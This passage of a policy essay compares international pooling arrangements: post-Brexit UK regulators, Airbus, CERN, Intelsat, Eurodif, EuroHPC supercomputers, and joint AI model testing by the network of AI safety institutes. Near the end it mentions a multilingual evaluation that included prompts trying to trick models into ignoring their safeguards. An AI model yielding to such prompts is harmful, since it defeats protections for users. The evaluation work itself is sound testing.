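The government has also given companies more time to supply safety data on chemicals already registered in the EU. The deadlines now fall between 2029 and 2031, and Wildlife and Countryside Link, a coalition of environmental groups, counts this as the third extension since the break. The minister responsible told Parliament that the change would not reduce any protections (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The change does not lower the legal standards, but the regulator uses these data to check whether companies understand the risks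 of what they sell, and it can check less until the data arrive.

### Returning without a vote

Britain has now agreed to return to the EU's food rules on weaker terms than it had as a member. Under a deal reached on 20 November 2026, it will adopt EU rules on food, animals and plants from 1 March 2028, and will keep adopting changes to them. FarmingUK's *UK-EU food deal risks putting British farming in a regulatory 'straitjacket'* reports that Britain will have no vote on those changes, though the government says Britain will have an early role in shaping them.

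Britain made the deal mainly for trade. The deal removes border checks, and the government estimates that it could add up to £5.1 billion a year to the economy by 2040. It therefore doesn't prove that the FSA failed, and a better-staffed FSA might not have changed the decision. Some supporters of Brexit object that accepting rules Britain has no role in setting undermines its independence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. and EU reach deals on trade and youth movement* (2026).

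Britain went from voting on shared rules to having sole authority over its own, and will soon follow shared rules without a vote. In exchange, it should regain some access to EU agencies, systems and databases. *Programme Update* (Howell-Jones, 2026), another FSA board paper, lists this access among the most important gains from an agreement, because it would help the FSA respond to unsafe food that crosses borders.

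It is less clear what will happen to the expertise the FSA has built since 2018. Sudworth expects companies to apply to the EU for approvals, so the FSA would no longer need its own authorisation service unless negotiators agreed exceptions. Its staff could help shape EU rules instead, if funding continues. In June 2026 the Food Standards Agency (2026) recorded its board's concern that uncertain funding after the current year could put capability at risk.

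### How Britain resumed certifying aircraft

Before a new type of aircraft can enter service, a regulator must check that its design meets safety standards, and it must order changes if a fault appears later. International rules give these duties to the state where the design organisation is based, called the state of design. Osborne's *UK Regulator Rebuilds State Of Design Capacity Post-Brexit* reports that Britain had delegated this work to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) almost two decades earlier.

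Many in the industry doubted that the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) could take back design certification from EASA. Aerospace Testing International (2020) reported that the owner of British Airways said the CAA lacked the necessary expertise. In 2017 the aerospace trade association ADS had estimated that replacing EASA's functions would take 200 to 300 people and £30 million a year. Yet the CAA's *Brexit & Aviation Safety* (2021), published the month after the UK left EASA, announced that the CAA had re-established its ability to certify designs.

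Three months after the break, Sir Stephen Hillier, then the CAA's chairman, told FlightGlobal why the gap had been smaller than people feared. EASA had never handled everything, and he thought a "very strong core foundation" had remained in Britain. The CAA then had about 1,200 employees, half of them in safety and airspace regulation. About 20 to 25 people had looked after British interests in aircraft design within EASA. Some came back and others chose to stay, so the CAA recruited to fill the remaining posts.

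The CAA also had less to do at first than a full replacement for EASA would have. Designs that EASA had certified before the break stayed valid, and Britain recognised existing EASA certificates and licences for up to two years. Britain was already the responsible authority for maintenance under international rules, so working procedures there barely changed. The CAA had also tested its new functions before it needed them. Tran would count that testing as stronger evidence of a workable alternative than the legal right to leave.

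Hillier had an obvious interest in saying that his organisation was ready, and he said it when the pandemic had grounded much air traffic. Later evidence is more mixed. When the CAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again after two fatal crashes, it said it had based its decision on EASA's work, according to Which?'s *When will the Boeing 737 Max fly in the UK*. In 2022 the CAA adopted EASA's standards for vertical take-off aircraft, which FutureFlight's *UK Adopts EASA's Special Conditions Approach to Certifying VTOL Aircraft* (2022) called a turnaround in policy. Batey's *UK Highlights Skills Challenge In Certifying New Flight Tech* describes the CAA as still rebuilding its capabilities and short of the skills to certify new technology. Certification delays were also a topic at a business aviation conference in 2025.

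By early 2026 the CAA had about 1,750 employees, according to Johnson (2026). Leaving EASA does not account for the whole increase, because the authority also has to deal with drones, air taxis and other new technology.

The CAA's core of experts seems to have been large enough for familiar work and for judging what others had done, but too small for new kinds of aircraft. Relying on a larger regulator's tests is sensible, and many countries do it, but it is a poor fallback if that regulator stops sharing its results or has not tested the thing in question.

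Aviation also shows that skill cannot replace a shared system. EGNOS is a European satellite system that helps aircraft land in poor visibility, and British users lost the service in June 2021. Regional airlines say the loss has severely affected reliability and safety, according to FLYER's *UK Government to review return to EGNOS*. The government promised to decide during 2026 whether to rejoin. Britain has also been slow to regain some legal access. In June 2026 it was still asking the EU to widen their aviation agreement to cover pilot licences, according to Parallel Parliament's *Aviation* (2026).

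### Does a network preserve skill better than a central agency?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), founded in 1995, relies on national agencies to assess new medicines. For each medicine, the EMA's scientific committee appoints two of its members to lead the assessment. Teams at those members' national agencies read the trial data and write the reports, and the EMA pays the agencies for the work. The whole committee discusses the reports and adopts an opinion, and the European Commission grants the licence.

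The committee chose leads largely for their expertise, so agencies with many specialists tended to get more assessments and so more practice. Britain's agencies were among the busiest. In 2018, as the EMA prepared for Britain's departure from the EU, it had to find new leads for more than 370 human and veterinary medicines that British agencies had been following.

Britain lost that work, the fees that came with it and its seat on the committee, but it kept the assessors' experience. On 2 December 2020 its medicines regulator, the MHRA, authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19, 19 days before the EMA recommended it. Britain was still applying EU law at the time, which allowed any member state to authorise a medicine temporarily in an emergency. People often present the early authorisation as a benefit of leaving, but it is better evidence that a state inside a pool can keep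 its skill and the right to use it in a crisis.

The MHRA had more trouble with routine work. It fell behind on clinical trial applications, and since January 2024 it has had a formal procedure for relying on decisions by trusted foreign regulators, including the EMA. Its experience resembles that of HSE and the CAA, although it started from a stronger position.

Comparing medicines with food supports the idea that a network preserves skill. The MHRA had led assessments for years, whereas the FSA had left most of them to a central European body and began with about ten risk assessors. Chemicals fit this idea less well, because HSE was overwhelmed even though EU member states had shared those evaluations too and it had some 250 staff with relevant experience.

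Much of this follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose ten states share 100 product assessments a year equally. A state that leaves has enough staff to do ten, whereas it would have no assessment staff if a central agency had done all 100. But companies will still want to sell most of those 100 products in its market, so it will be up to 90 assessments short. It can hire more people, approve fewer products or accept its former partners' results, and British regulators have done all three.

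A network therefore preserves the ability to do some of the assessments and to judge the rest. Keeping the ability to do assessments helps the members that regularly lead them, but a small state that mostly reads others' reports may be no better off than under a central agency.

### Airbus and CERN

Advocates of jointly built AI models often cite Airbus and CERN. Both produced things that no European state was likely to build alone, and both left member countries with considerable skill, though not always the same skill they had at the start.

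French and German companies founded Airbus as a consortium in 1970, and Spain's CASA joined the following year. The partners divided the work on each aircraft. The British government had withdrawn from the project in 1969, but the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor and made the wings of the first Airbus, the A300. Britain returned as a partner in 1979, when the state-owned British Aerospace took a 20% share. Its successor, BAE Systems, sold that share in 2006.

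British workers still make Airbus wings, despite the government's first withdrawal and the sale of the British stake. But Britain no longer builds complete jet airliners, and its last programme ended in the early 2000s. France and Germany kept large final assembly lines, while Spain specialised in tail sections and other parts. None of these countries could quickly produce a large airliner without the others. Their industries survived as parts of one company, in which the French, German and Spanish states still own shares and the British state does not.

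This left Britain with less to fall back on but perhaps more bargaining power, because Airbus could not easily move the design and manufacture of its wings. Whether Britain lost overall depends on what would have happened otherwise. The Dutch manufacturer Fokker never became a full Airbus partner, continued to build its own airliners and went bankrupt in 1996. This is only one case, but it suggests that a complete national aircraft industry was not a safe alternative for a middle-sized European country.

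CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, left its members with a different kind of skill. Twelve states founded it in 1954. Each member has one vote in its governing council, although richer members pay more. CERN's staff of roughly 2,500 runs the accelerators, but teams mainly from universities and institutes in dozens of countries design and build the large detectors and analyse the results. More than 10,000 researchers use the laboratory, and most have jobs in their home countries. A physicist from Portugal can spend years on a CERN experiment while training students in Lisbon.

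As the cost of European particle physics grew, Britain closed its two national accelerators for the field, NINA in 1977 and Nimrod in 1978. Both sites went on to build machines that use X-rays and neutrons to study materials, so Britain kept some of its engineering teams and their accelerator skills. But it no longer had its own facilities for the kind of research CERN does.

Members can leave CERN and come back, as Spain did when it left in 1969, eight years after joining, and returned in 1983. A departing state keeps its trained physicists, but no member could replace the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine. Most physicists can tolerate this dependence because their experiments, unlike hospital care in a crisis, can usually wait.

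### When one member controls the facility

Unlike CERN and Airbus, Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, had from the beginning a member that the others could neither outvote nor do without. Under its interim agreements of 1964, the American company Comsat held 61% of the shares and managed the system. Important decisions needed votes exceeding the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat could block any decision, even if all the other members supported it. New members diluted Comsat's share, but the agreements guaranteed that it would not fall below 50.6%.

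The other members accepted this because the United States had the satellites and the rockets, but they insisted that the arrangement be temporary. Permanent agreements came into force in 1973, after long negotiations. They tied each member's share to its use of the network, capped any member's vote on the board at 40%, and moved management from Comsat to an international staff over several years. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the mid-1980s.

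Intelsat is the most encouraging precedent for states that would join an AI pool as junior partners, because its own junior members gained much more say within a decade. They gained it because the interim agreements required members to renegotiate and because the United States wanted a single global network, which it could not have without the other members. A dominant member that needs little from its partners would have less reason to give up control.

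Members also got access well before they gained much skill or a fallback of their own. American companies built the early satellites. When France and Germany wanted to launch their own experimental communications satellite, Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. This limit on access helped persuade European states to pay for their own rocket as a fallback, which they had not previously thought worth the money. The rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979.

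Iran's experience with Eurodif was much worse. Eurodif was a French-led company set up in 1973 to enrich uranium for nuclear power stations at a plant in southern France. After Sweden dropped out, Iran acquired a share of about 10% in 1975 through a joint company with France. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion towards the plant and expected a tenth of its output.

Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant in France. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled much of the nuclear programme and stopped its payments, but later demanded its share of the uranium. France refused to deliver it. A settlement in 1991 ended the dispute by repaying Iran's loan with interest and letting it keep its shares, but without a right to the uranium. Because Iran had stopped paying, this was not simply a host state seizing a partner's property. Still, Iran had no way to obtain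 the uranium, because the plant was in France and France had not shared the enrichment technology.

Belgium and Spain each held about 11% of Eurodif, close to Iran's share, but did not lose access as Iran did. A state's shareholding was therefore a poor guide to its access, which depended on whether it stayed on good terms with the host state. An investor cannot know whether those relations will last the 30 years a plant may run. Exit clauses can promise compensation, but Iran's came twelve years late and did not replace the fuel.

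### The cases compared

The scores below are judgements. The first three columns describe the period of membership unless a date appears. The fallback column describes the member's position outside the pool or without its product.

| Pool and member | Say | Access | Skill | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU food and chemicals bodies: Britain | Medium: votes on shared rules | High | Low in food risk assessment, medium in chemicals | Low: long queues and lost data |
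| EASA: Britain | Medium: influence through its experts | High | Medium to high | Medium: resumed design work at once, but leaned on EASA |
| EMA: Britain | High: led many assessments | High | High | Medium: strong assessors, too few for all routine work |
| Airbus: Britain | Medium as part-owner, low since 2006 | High: airlines can buy the aircraft | High in wings, low in complete airliners | Low |
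| CERN: typical member | Medium: one vote each | High | High | Low for the largest experiments |
| Intelsat: members other than the United States | Low until 1973, then medium | High | Low at first, then rising | Low at first, higher once Europe had its own rockets |
| Eurodif: Iran | Low | None | Low | Low |

Access is high in every row but one, partly because people choose famous pools as precedents, and those are mostly pools that delivered something. A fair sample would include more that collapsed before they built anything. The table also can't show that high skill came from the pool. Britain had excellent medicines assessors before the EMA existed, which may be why it led so many assessments.

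With those cautions, the cases suggest that skill depends on who does the daily work. Britain kept the most skill where its own people had continued to assess medicines, oversee airlines or build wings. Having a vote was not enough to preserve skill. Britain voted on EU food rules but still needed six times as many risk assessors. Skill also did not guarantee that a country could do the work alone when that work needed a machine or data that stayed with the pool.

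### Why AI may be a harder case

Aircraft and medicines change slowly, so a regulator can rely on earlier assessments for a while. An airliner design can stay in production for decades, and a medicine's chemical composition does not change after approval. This is why Britain could accept EASA's existing certificates for two years while it recruited. AI developers often replace or alter their leading models within months, so a state that left a joint testing body could not rely on the body's last reports for nearly as long.

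The speed of change in AI also affects how long it takes to rebuild skill, but the direction is less obvious. If an AI tester needed five years to become fully competent, as HSE's chemicals staff do, the models would change many times during the training, so losing an experienced team would do more harm. But some of what that team knew would soon be out of date anyway, and a good newcomer might catch up faster than a new toxicologist can. The British cases cannot show which effect is larger, because toxicology changes too slowly for the second one to appear.

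Pesticide regulators and AI testing bodies also differ in their access to information. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in Britain has to give the regulator, HSE, safety data. If it doesn't, British law can keep the product off the market, although ministers have postponed some deadlines. HSE's main problem was finding enough people to read the data. A national AI testing body might have enough people and still need the developer's permission to get the information.

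## Does shared computing leave members with compute of their own?

States that buy a supercomputer together don't need a developer's permission to use it. European governments have been pooling money for such machines since 2018, when the EU set up the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Canada joined in October 2026. What a member gets from EuroHPC depends heavily on whether it paid for a particular machine and where that machine is located.

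### How EuroHPC pays for a machine and divides its time

One or more states propose a computing centre to host a new machine, and EuroHPC's governing board chooses among the proposals. The winning centre runs the machine day to day. States that back a site together form a "hosting consortium", which the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* (2020) defines as a group that has agreed to contribute to buying and operating the computer. A state can therefore hold a claim on a machine in another country.

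*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* sets separate ownership rules for each type of machine. For the largest ones, the EU pays up to half the cost of purchase and operation, and the host state or consortium pays the rest. EuroHPC owns the machine but can transfer it to the hosting centre after at least five years. For mid-range machines, the EU pays up to 35% of the purchase price and nothing towards running costs, and EuroHPC shares ownership with its national partner.

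The EU's share of the computing time on a EuroHPC machine matches its share of the cost, up to a maximum of half. The states that paid the rest divide the remaining hours among themselves. Researchers and firms in any participating state can apply for the EU's hours, but no state has a quota because EuroHPC judges applications on merit.

On the governing board, the European Commission casts half the votes as a block for the EU, and the participating states hold the other half. The Commission can therefore stop a decision but can't pass one alone. When the board decides how to buy or run a particular machine, each state's voting weight depends on what it contributed to that machine.

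The other members of EuroHPC can't outvote the Commission, just as the other members of Intelsat couldn't outvote Comsat in the early years. But EU governments have many other ways to influence the Commission, while Canada and Britain, which take part in EuroHPC from outside the EU, have fewer.

### What Germany gets from JUPITER

In June 2022, EuroHPC chose Jülich, a German research centre, as the site for the JUPITER supercomputer. The €500 million budget covered buying the machine and running it for several years. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where Jülich is, split the rest. The machine opened in September 2025.

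JUPITER has about 24,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Running nonstop, they would supply about 210 million GPU-hours a year. German bodies allocate Germany's half, 105 million hours, by their own procedures. If the 39 participating states shared the EU's half equally, each would get 2.7 million hours, or the use of about 300 GPUs all year. In practice, some states will win much more than that and others will win nothing.

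Measured in GPU hours, this is only a fair deal for Germany. For the €250 million that its governments paid, Germany could have bought a machine half the size and kept all of it, which would have provided the same 105 million hours if the price per chip were the same. Germany also paid part of the EU's half through its contribution to the EU budget. By sharing the larger machine, it gained the ability to run a single job on all 24,000 GPUs. It also has the machine on its own territory, and the engineers who keep it running.

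A state that joins a consortium gets something between a machine of its own and access to a shared one. LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, cost about €200 million. EuroHPC paid half, Finland about a quarter, and a group of other countries, including Belgium and Poland, the rest. Each country in the group gets computing hours in proportion to its payment and decides which of its own researchers use them. The consortium countries also supply experts to LUMI's user support team, many of whom work from their home countries. In the earlier pools, members kept the most skill where their own people did the daily work, so the support work may be worth more to Belgium in the long run than the hours.

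| Position in the pool | What the state pays for | Computing time | What remains if the others shut it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host: Germany with JUPITER | Half of the machine | Half, and a chance at the EU's half | The machine itself |
| Consortium member: Belgium with LUMI | A small share of the machine | A matching share, and a chance at the EU's half | A legal claim and some trained staff |
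| Participant with no share: Canada | EU research programmes | A chance at the EU's half | Whatever it has at home |

Switzerland's experience shows that a consortium share is more secure than general membership. In 2021, during a wider dispute with the EU, Switzerland lost its association with the EU's research programme and, as a result, its place in EuroHPC. Swiss researchers could no longer compete for the EU's computing hours, but they continued to use LUMI because their government had bought a share of it. The share would not have protected their access in a dispute with Finland, which hosts LUMI.

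The right to apply for hours can also give members less compute than they might expect. When EuroHPC began offering time to AI companies in 2025, its "fast lane" for experienced users allowed up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months, equivalent to running about 23 GPUs continuously. A start-up can adapt an existing model with that, but a government that wanted to train a large one would have to win a place in the slower competition for large projects.

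### From supercomputers to Gigafactories

EuroHPC's newer projects focus more on AI. By October 2025 it had selected 19 AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres with chips suited to AI and staff who help companies use them. According to Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory*, one of them is getting a new €387.8 million machine, which will sit next to LUMI, use chips from the American company AMD and start work in 2027.

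AI Gigafactories would be much larger, with more than 100,000 AI chips each. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports that the EU invited bids for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. The EU and national governments would put in up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

Eunews (2026) reports that the first Gigafactory could be running from 2027. This seems optimistic, given that JUPITER took more than three years with less than a quarter of the chips, though companies often build faster than public bodies. The timetable has already moved once. According to the OECD site's article, five Gigafactories were expected to deliver their chips by 2027, but the EU only opened the bidding in mid-2026. Diario Libre's *Ocho gigantes industriales europeos unen fuerzas* (2026) reports that on 2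 December 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, still described the seven sites as something the Commission wanted to promote.

The change in ownership matters more than the delay. Companies will lead the Gigafactories and provide most of the money. In France, for example, the electricity company EDF is bidding with Orange, Capgemini and several others. Under the amendment that EU Monitor reproduces, the legal entity representing each consortium must have its headquarters in the EU, and people or companies established there must control it. This prevents direct foreign control, but it doesn't give any member state a vote on how a company runs its data centre.

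States might still get more computing time this way, even with less say. If governments paid a third of the cost of a Gigafactory with 100,000 chips and received a third of its time, they would have the equivalent of about 33,000 chips, more than the whole of JUPITER. Much would depend on the contract. In its proposal for the Gigafactories, published by the Austrian Parliament, the Commission promises that researchers, public bodies, start-ups and industry across the member states will be able to use them, but "under specific access conditions".

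Seven large sites in a union of 27 states will also leave most members without one. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission and national governments had not coordinated their AI measures effectively. Competition to host a Gigafactory could make coordination worse.

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, covers data centres more generally. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years while keeping a balanced spread across member states, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The Commission also wants to reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. LexBlog reports that European providers' share of their own market has been falling since 2017, when it was about 29%. Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text before the act can become law.

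The act would make it easier to build data centres under common rules, but it would not give members a joint claim on what companies build. It could still give more states a fallback, since more of them would have some machines on their territory. But a balanced spread of data centres would make it harder to build the very large single sites that are best for training.

Europe's computing capacity so far seems to be growing no faster than the rest of the world's. The article on the OECD's site put Europe's share of the world's capacity at 5% in October 2025, with American firms at nearly three-quarters and China at 15%. Von der Leyen gave the same 5% figure for the EU in December 2026, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

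### What followed Macron's call to pool computing power

On 22 September 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron proposed a much wider pool at the UN General Assembly. He said a "coalition of independents", meaning states that did not want to become vassals of the United States or China, should combine their computing capacity and investment to develop a shared open-source frontier model. Boursorama's *Macron appelle à redonner toute sa place à l'ONU* (2026) reported his remarks.

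By November, Macron was proposing a more European and more commercial project. Njeh (2026), in *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*, reported that he wanted Europe to have a gigawatt of new capacity before the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years, with part of the capacity reserved for European users. He said this would keep the French developer Mistral in the competition. JUPITER draws less than 20 megawatts, so a gigawatt would power more than 50 machines like it. But if the data centre mostly served Mistral, it would be quite different from a model that many states own.

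The first actual pool was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it at a summit in Paris on 2 December, and it will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The French presidency values the first phase at over €1 billion. Private partners, including AMD and the German group Schwarz, have promised about €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help.

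The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Supplying that would take about 11,400 GPUs running continuously, slightly fewer than in Germany's own half of JUPITER. Although large for a research laboratory, the contribution would be modest for seven countries that include the EU's three largest economies.

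The governments plan to put their computing hours into a consortium, which will own the laboratory. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. In Hooghe and Marks's terms, most of this is delegation. Poland could contribute hours and have little influence over which projects receive them. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that a Polish professor, Piotr Sankowski, is on the committee that will help choose the laboratory's management. But according to Libnanews, the committee's researchers serve in a personal capacity, so he does not represent the Polish government.

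EFAI is also a different project from the one Macron described at the UN. Its founders want to study models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science, and they have not yet decided the terms on which others may use the results. EFAI should begin operating in the second quarter of 2027. Mistral and the Dutch company ASML separately agreed to expand Europe's computing capacity, but Macron said the summit's projects had no timelines or budgets yet, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026).

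The founders haven't said which machines will supply EFAI's hours. If the hours come from one site, the laboratory could run experiments on more than 11,000 GPUs at once. If ten sites each supply a tenth, it would be limited to about 1,100 at a time unless it found a way to link the sites.

### Training one model on machines in several countries

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on copies of the same model. Each calculates how the parameters should change to better fit its share of the data. The chips then combine these changes and update every copy. Fast cables inside one building let them repeat this many thousands of times without much waiting, but the links between countries are far slower.

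Federated learning reduces how often the sites have to communicate. A coordinator sends the same starting model to each site. Each site trains its copy for a while on data that stay at the site, then sends back only the changes to the parameters. The coordinator averages these changes, updates the model and sends it out for the next round.

GENCI, France's national agency for high-performance computing, and the University of Bristol in England are working together on such methods. According to the article on the OECD's site, their approach lets national computing centres contribute to shared training while keeping complete control of their data and machines. This is attractive for a pool because a member that leaves still has its machine and the people who run it.

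Suppose distant sites jointly train a model with 100 billion parameters over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of changes comes to 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send, and the combined version takes another 16 seconds to return. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, the chips sit idle for about three-quarters of the time. If the sites exchange changes only every 500 steps, the chips are idle for less than 1% of the time.

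However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them gives a somewhat worse result than training a single model, and the sites may need more steps to reach the same quality. The slowest site can also delay the rest, especially when members have different equipment. JUPITER's chips come from Nvidia and the new Finnish machine's from AMD, so engineers would have to make the same training program run well on both.

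Some practical evidence suggests that the loss can be small. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on machines on three continents. It reported that the chips were computing 83% of the time, compared with 96% when all the machines were in the United States. But it used only about a hundred chips, and its model was far from the frontier. The same figures may not hold for several national supercomputers with thousands of chips each.

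Keeping data on site doesn't fully protect them. Researchers have reconstructed pieces of training data from the parameter changes that sites exchange. Hospitals in a joint project would therefore need further protection, such as encryption or added noise, which usually takes more time or reduces accuracy.

### Do governments know what the machines are for?

All this assumes that members have a use for the hours. Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, doubts that most governments do. He distinguishes four things that a state might want domestic compute for:

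- running a few AI systems that are too sensitive or too important to run abroad
- running all the AI that the country uses
- training specialised models, for example on military or industrial data
- training frontier models

Different aims need different chips and buildings. A state that mainly wants to run sensitive systems needs very secure data centres, perhaps with older chips, while frontier training needs huge numbers of the newest chips and some of the best researchers in the world. Leicht argues that a government that buys chips before choosing its aim is likely to end up with too few for the most ambitious aims and the wrong kind for the modest ones. In 2025 he found that most middle powers' projects had few special security measures, few ambitious training plans and no clear estimates of demand.

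The Gigafactories look vulnerable to this criticism. The EU wants them to train, adapt and run advanced models for start-ups, large companies, universities and governments, which covers all four aims. Leicht estimated that the Gigafactories and France's other plans would together supply perhaps 2% of the world's compute. That is too little to give Europe much power over the market, and dividing it among so many purposes makes it less useful for each.

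EuroHPC's scientific machines are easier to defend. Climate scientists and physicists had uses for supercomputers long before the current interest in AI, and they have to justify their projects before they get computing time. Leicht's four categories leave out this kind of work. It may not give a country much strategic power, but it is a good reason to buy a supercomputer.

One could also reply that governments need compute before they know exactly what it is for. Nobody can store AI output, so a country that loses its foreign supply feels the effect at once, as Leicht himself points out. It could not build a data centre in time. The risk is plausible, since von der Leyen said in December that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

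Leicht accepts that spare capacity has some option value, but thinks the capacity will last only if paying customers or a firm political commitment support it. Chips wear out and become obsolete, and voters may lose patience with a half-empty data centre. Pooling could make the reserve cheaper. If six states each need 1,000 chips in an emergency, and their emergencies never overlap, a shared reserve of 1,000 is enough for all of them.

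Unfortunately, the emergency that worries these governments most would probably not come to one state at a time. If an American company or the American government cut off Europe's AI services, all six would need their 1,000 chips on the same day, and the common reserve would cover a sixth of the need. Sharing works well for a cyberattack on one country's hospitals and poorly for a trade dispute with the whole group. (Home-grown data centres would not remove the second risk entirely, because Europe still depends on chips that American companies design. Macron admitted as much the day after the Paris summit, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026).)

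I therefore expect a useful reserve to start with each government listing the services it must keep running, estimating how many chips they need, and writing that number into the hosting agreement before construction starts.

### States that cannot afford a share

Chatham House expects even middle powers to struggle to meet their demand for computing infrastructure without sharing resources. Poorer states have less to contribute, so they would get very little from a scheme like EuroHPC, which allocates computing hours according to how much each member pays in.

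Southern Africa has tried a cheaper method. After the University of Texas retired its Ranger supercomputer in 2013, part of it went to South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing. The centre divided the equipment into small clusters for universities in South Africa and other countries in the region, and trained local staff to run them. Later donations of used machines were handled the same way.

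A newer scheme, the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, puts more emphasis on access. Italy and the UN Development Programme opened it in Rome in 2025, partly to help African companies obtain computing time. A start-up in Nairobi could use far better chips this way than those in any retired cluster, but it would depend on the donors to renew the offer and would not learn how to run the machines.

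The old clusters are much too slow to train a large model, and they use a lot of electricity for the work they do. However, the universities own them, so they wouldn't lose access if policy changed in Texas or Rome. The technicians who learned on them could also run better machines if their governments manage to buy any.

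## Does joint testing of AI models build national expertise or replace it?

Testing an AI model takes far less computing power than training one, so states that could never afford a share of a machine like JUPITER may still be able to test models themselves. Ten governments have been testing models together since 2024 and have published three joint exercises in enough detail to show which members did what.

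### What an evaluation body needs

A body that evaluates AI models needs access to them, skilled staff, compute, and some power to act on what it finds. With minimal access, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, but some tests also require them to examine its internal workings. The power to act can range from publishing a critical report to keeping a model off the market.

Governments can share staff and compute fairly easily. They can lend each other researchers, open a secure laboratory to visitors, or publish their testing software. Access to models is harder to share because developers usually grant it to a particular body on confidential terms. If Britain's institute tests an unreleased model, for example, it can't simply pass the model on to Kenya's. The power to act on test results comes from national law, and governments could pool it only by agreeing in advance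 to follow a joint verdict.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who decided what to test and how in twelve African evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025, and who controlled the compute, data, money and model access. African researchers designed the tests in six of the projects that ran models. In four of these, they relied on resources that outside providers could withdraw, and Adan and colleagues rated them only partly independent. In the other two, the researchers also controlled the resources, and their independence was high.

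This result is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence. But the two most independent projects were also fairly cheap. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end processors, and a South African team used university computers and rented cloud services. In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to a team in Barcelona, which did all the analysis on one ordinary graphics card. The hospitals could probably have obtained a similar card, but they had no part in designing the study.

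### A network that shares methods

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten were members when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

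In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government announced both changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The network's new name is accurate, because the members mostly compare ways of measuring what models do.

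The network does not pool authority in Hooghe and Marks's sense, because its members have not agreed to be bound by its findings. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warned against treating the results of the network's second exercise as a sign that any model was unsafe or fit for release. Members also remain free to pursue their own aims. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

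In July 2026, the members completed a guidance document, the closest they have come to a common rule. It advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping records.

### What the three joint exercises found

In the first exercise, a trial run in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same school mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Singapore initially scored the model at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and America at 96.4%. The three teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together and found they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final number. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%, according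 to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

The teams' scores on a reading test were further apart, at 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. The American team had spent more time on its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. Differences this large would matter if governments wrote test scores into law. If they agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill, the same model could be restricted in America and allowed in Britain.

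Singapore and Japan led the network's second exercise, presented in February 2025, which tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were equally safe in ten languages. The members prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that human reviewers accepted on average 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but on privacy the English answers were about 8 points worse than those in the best other language for one model and 14 points worse for the other.

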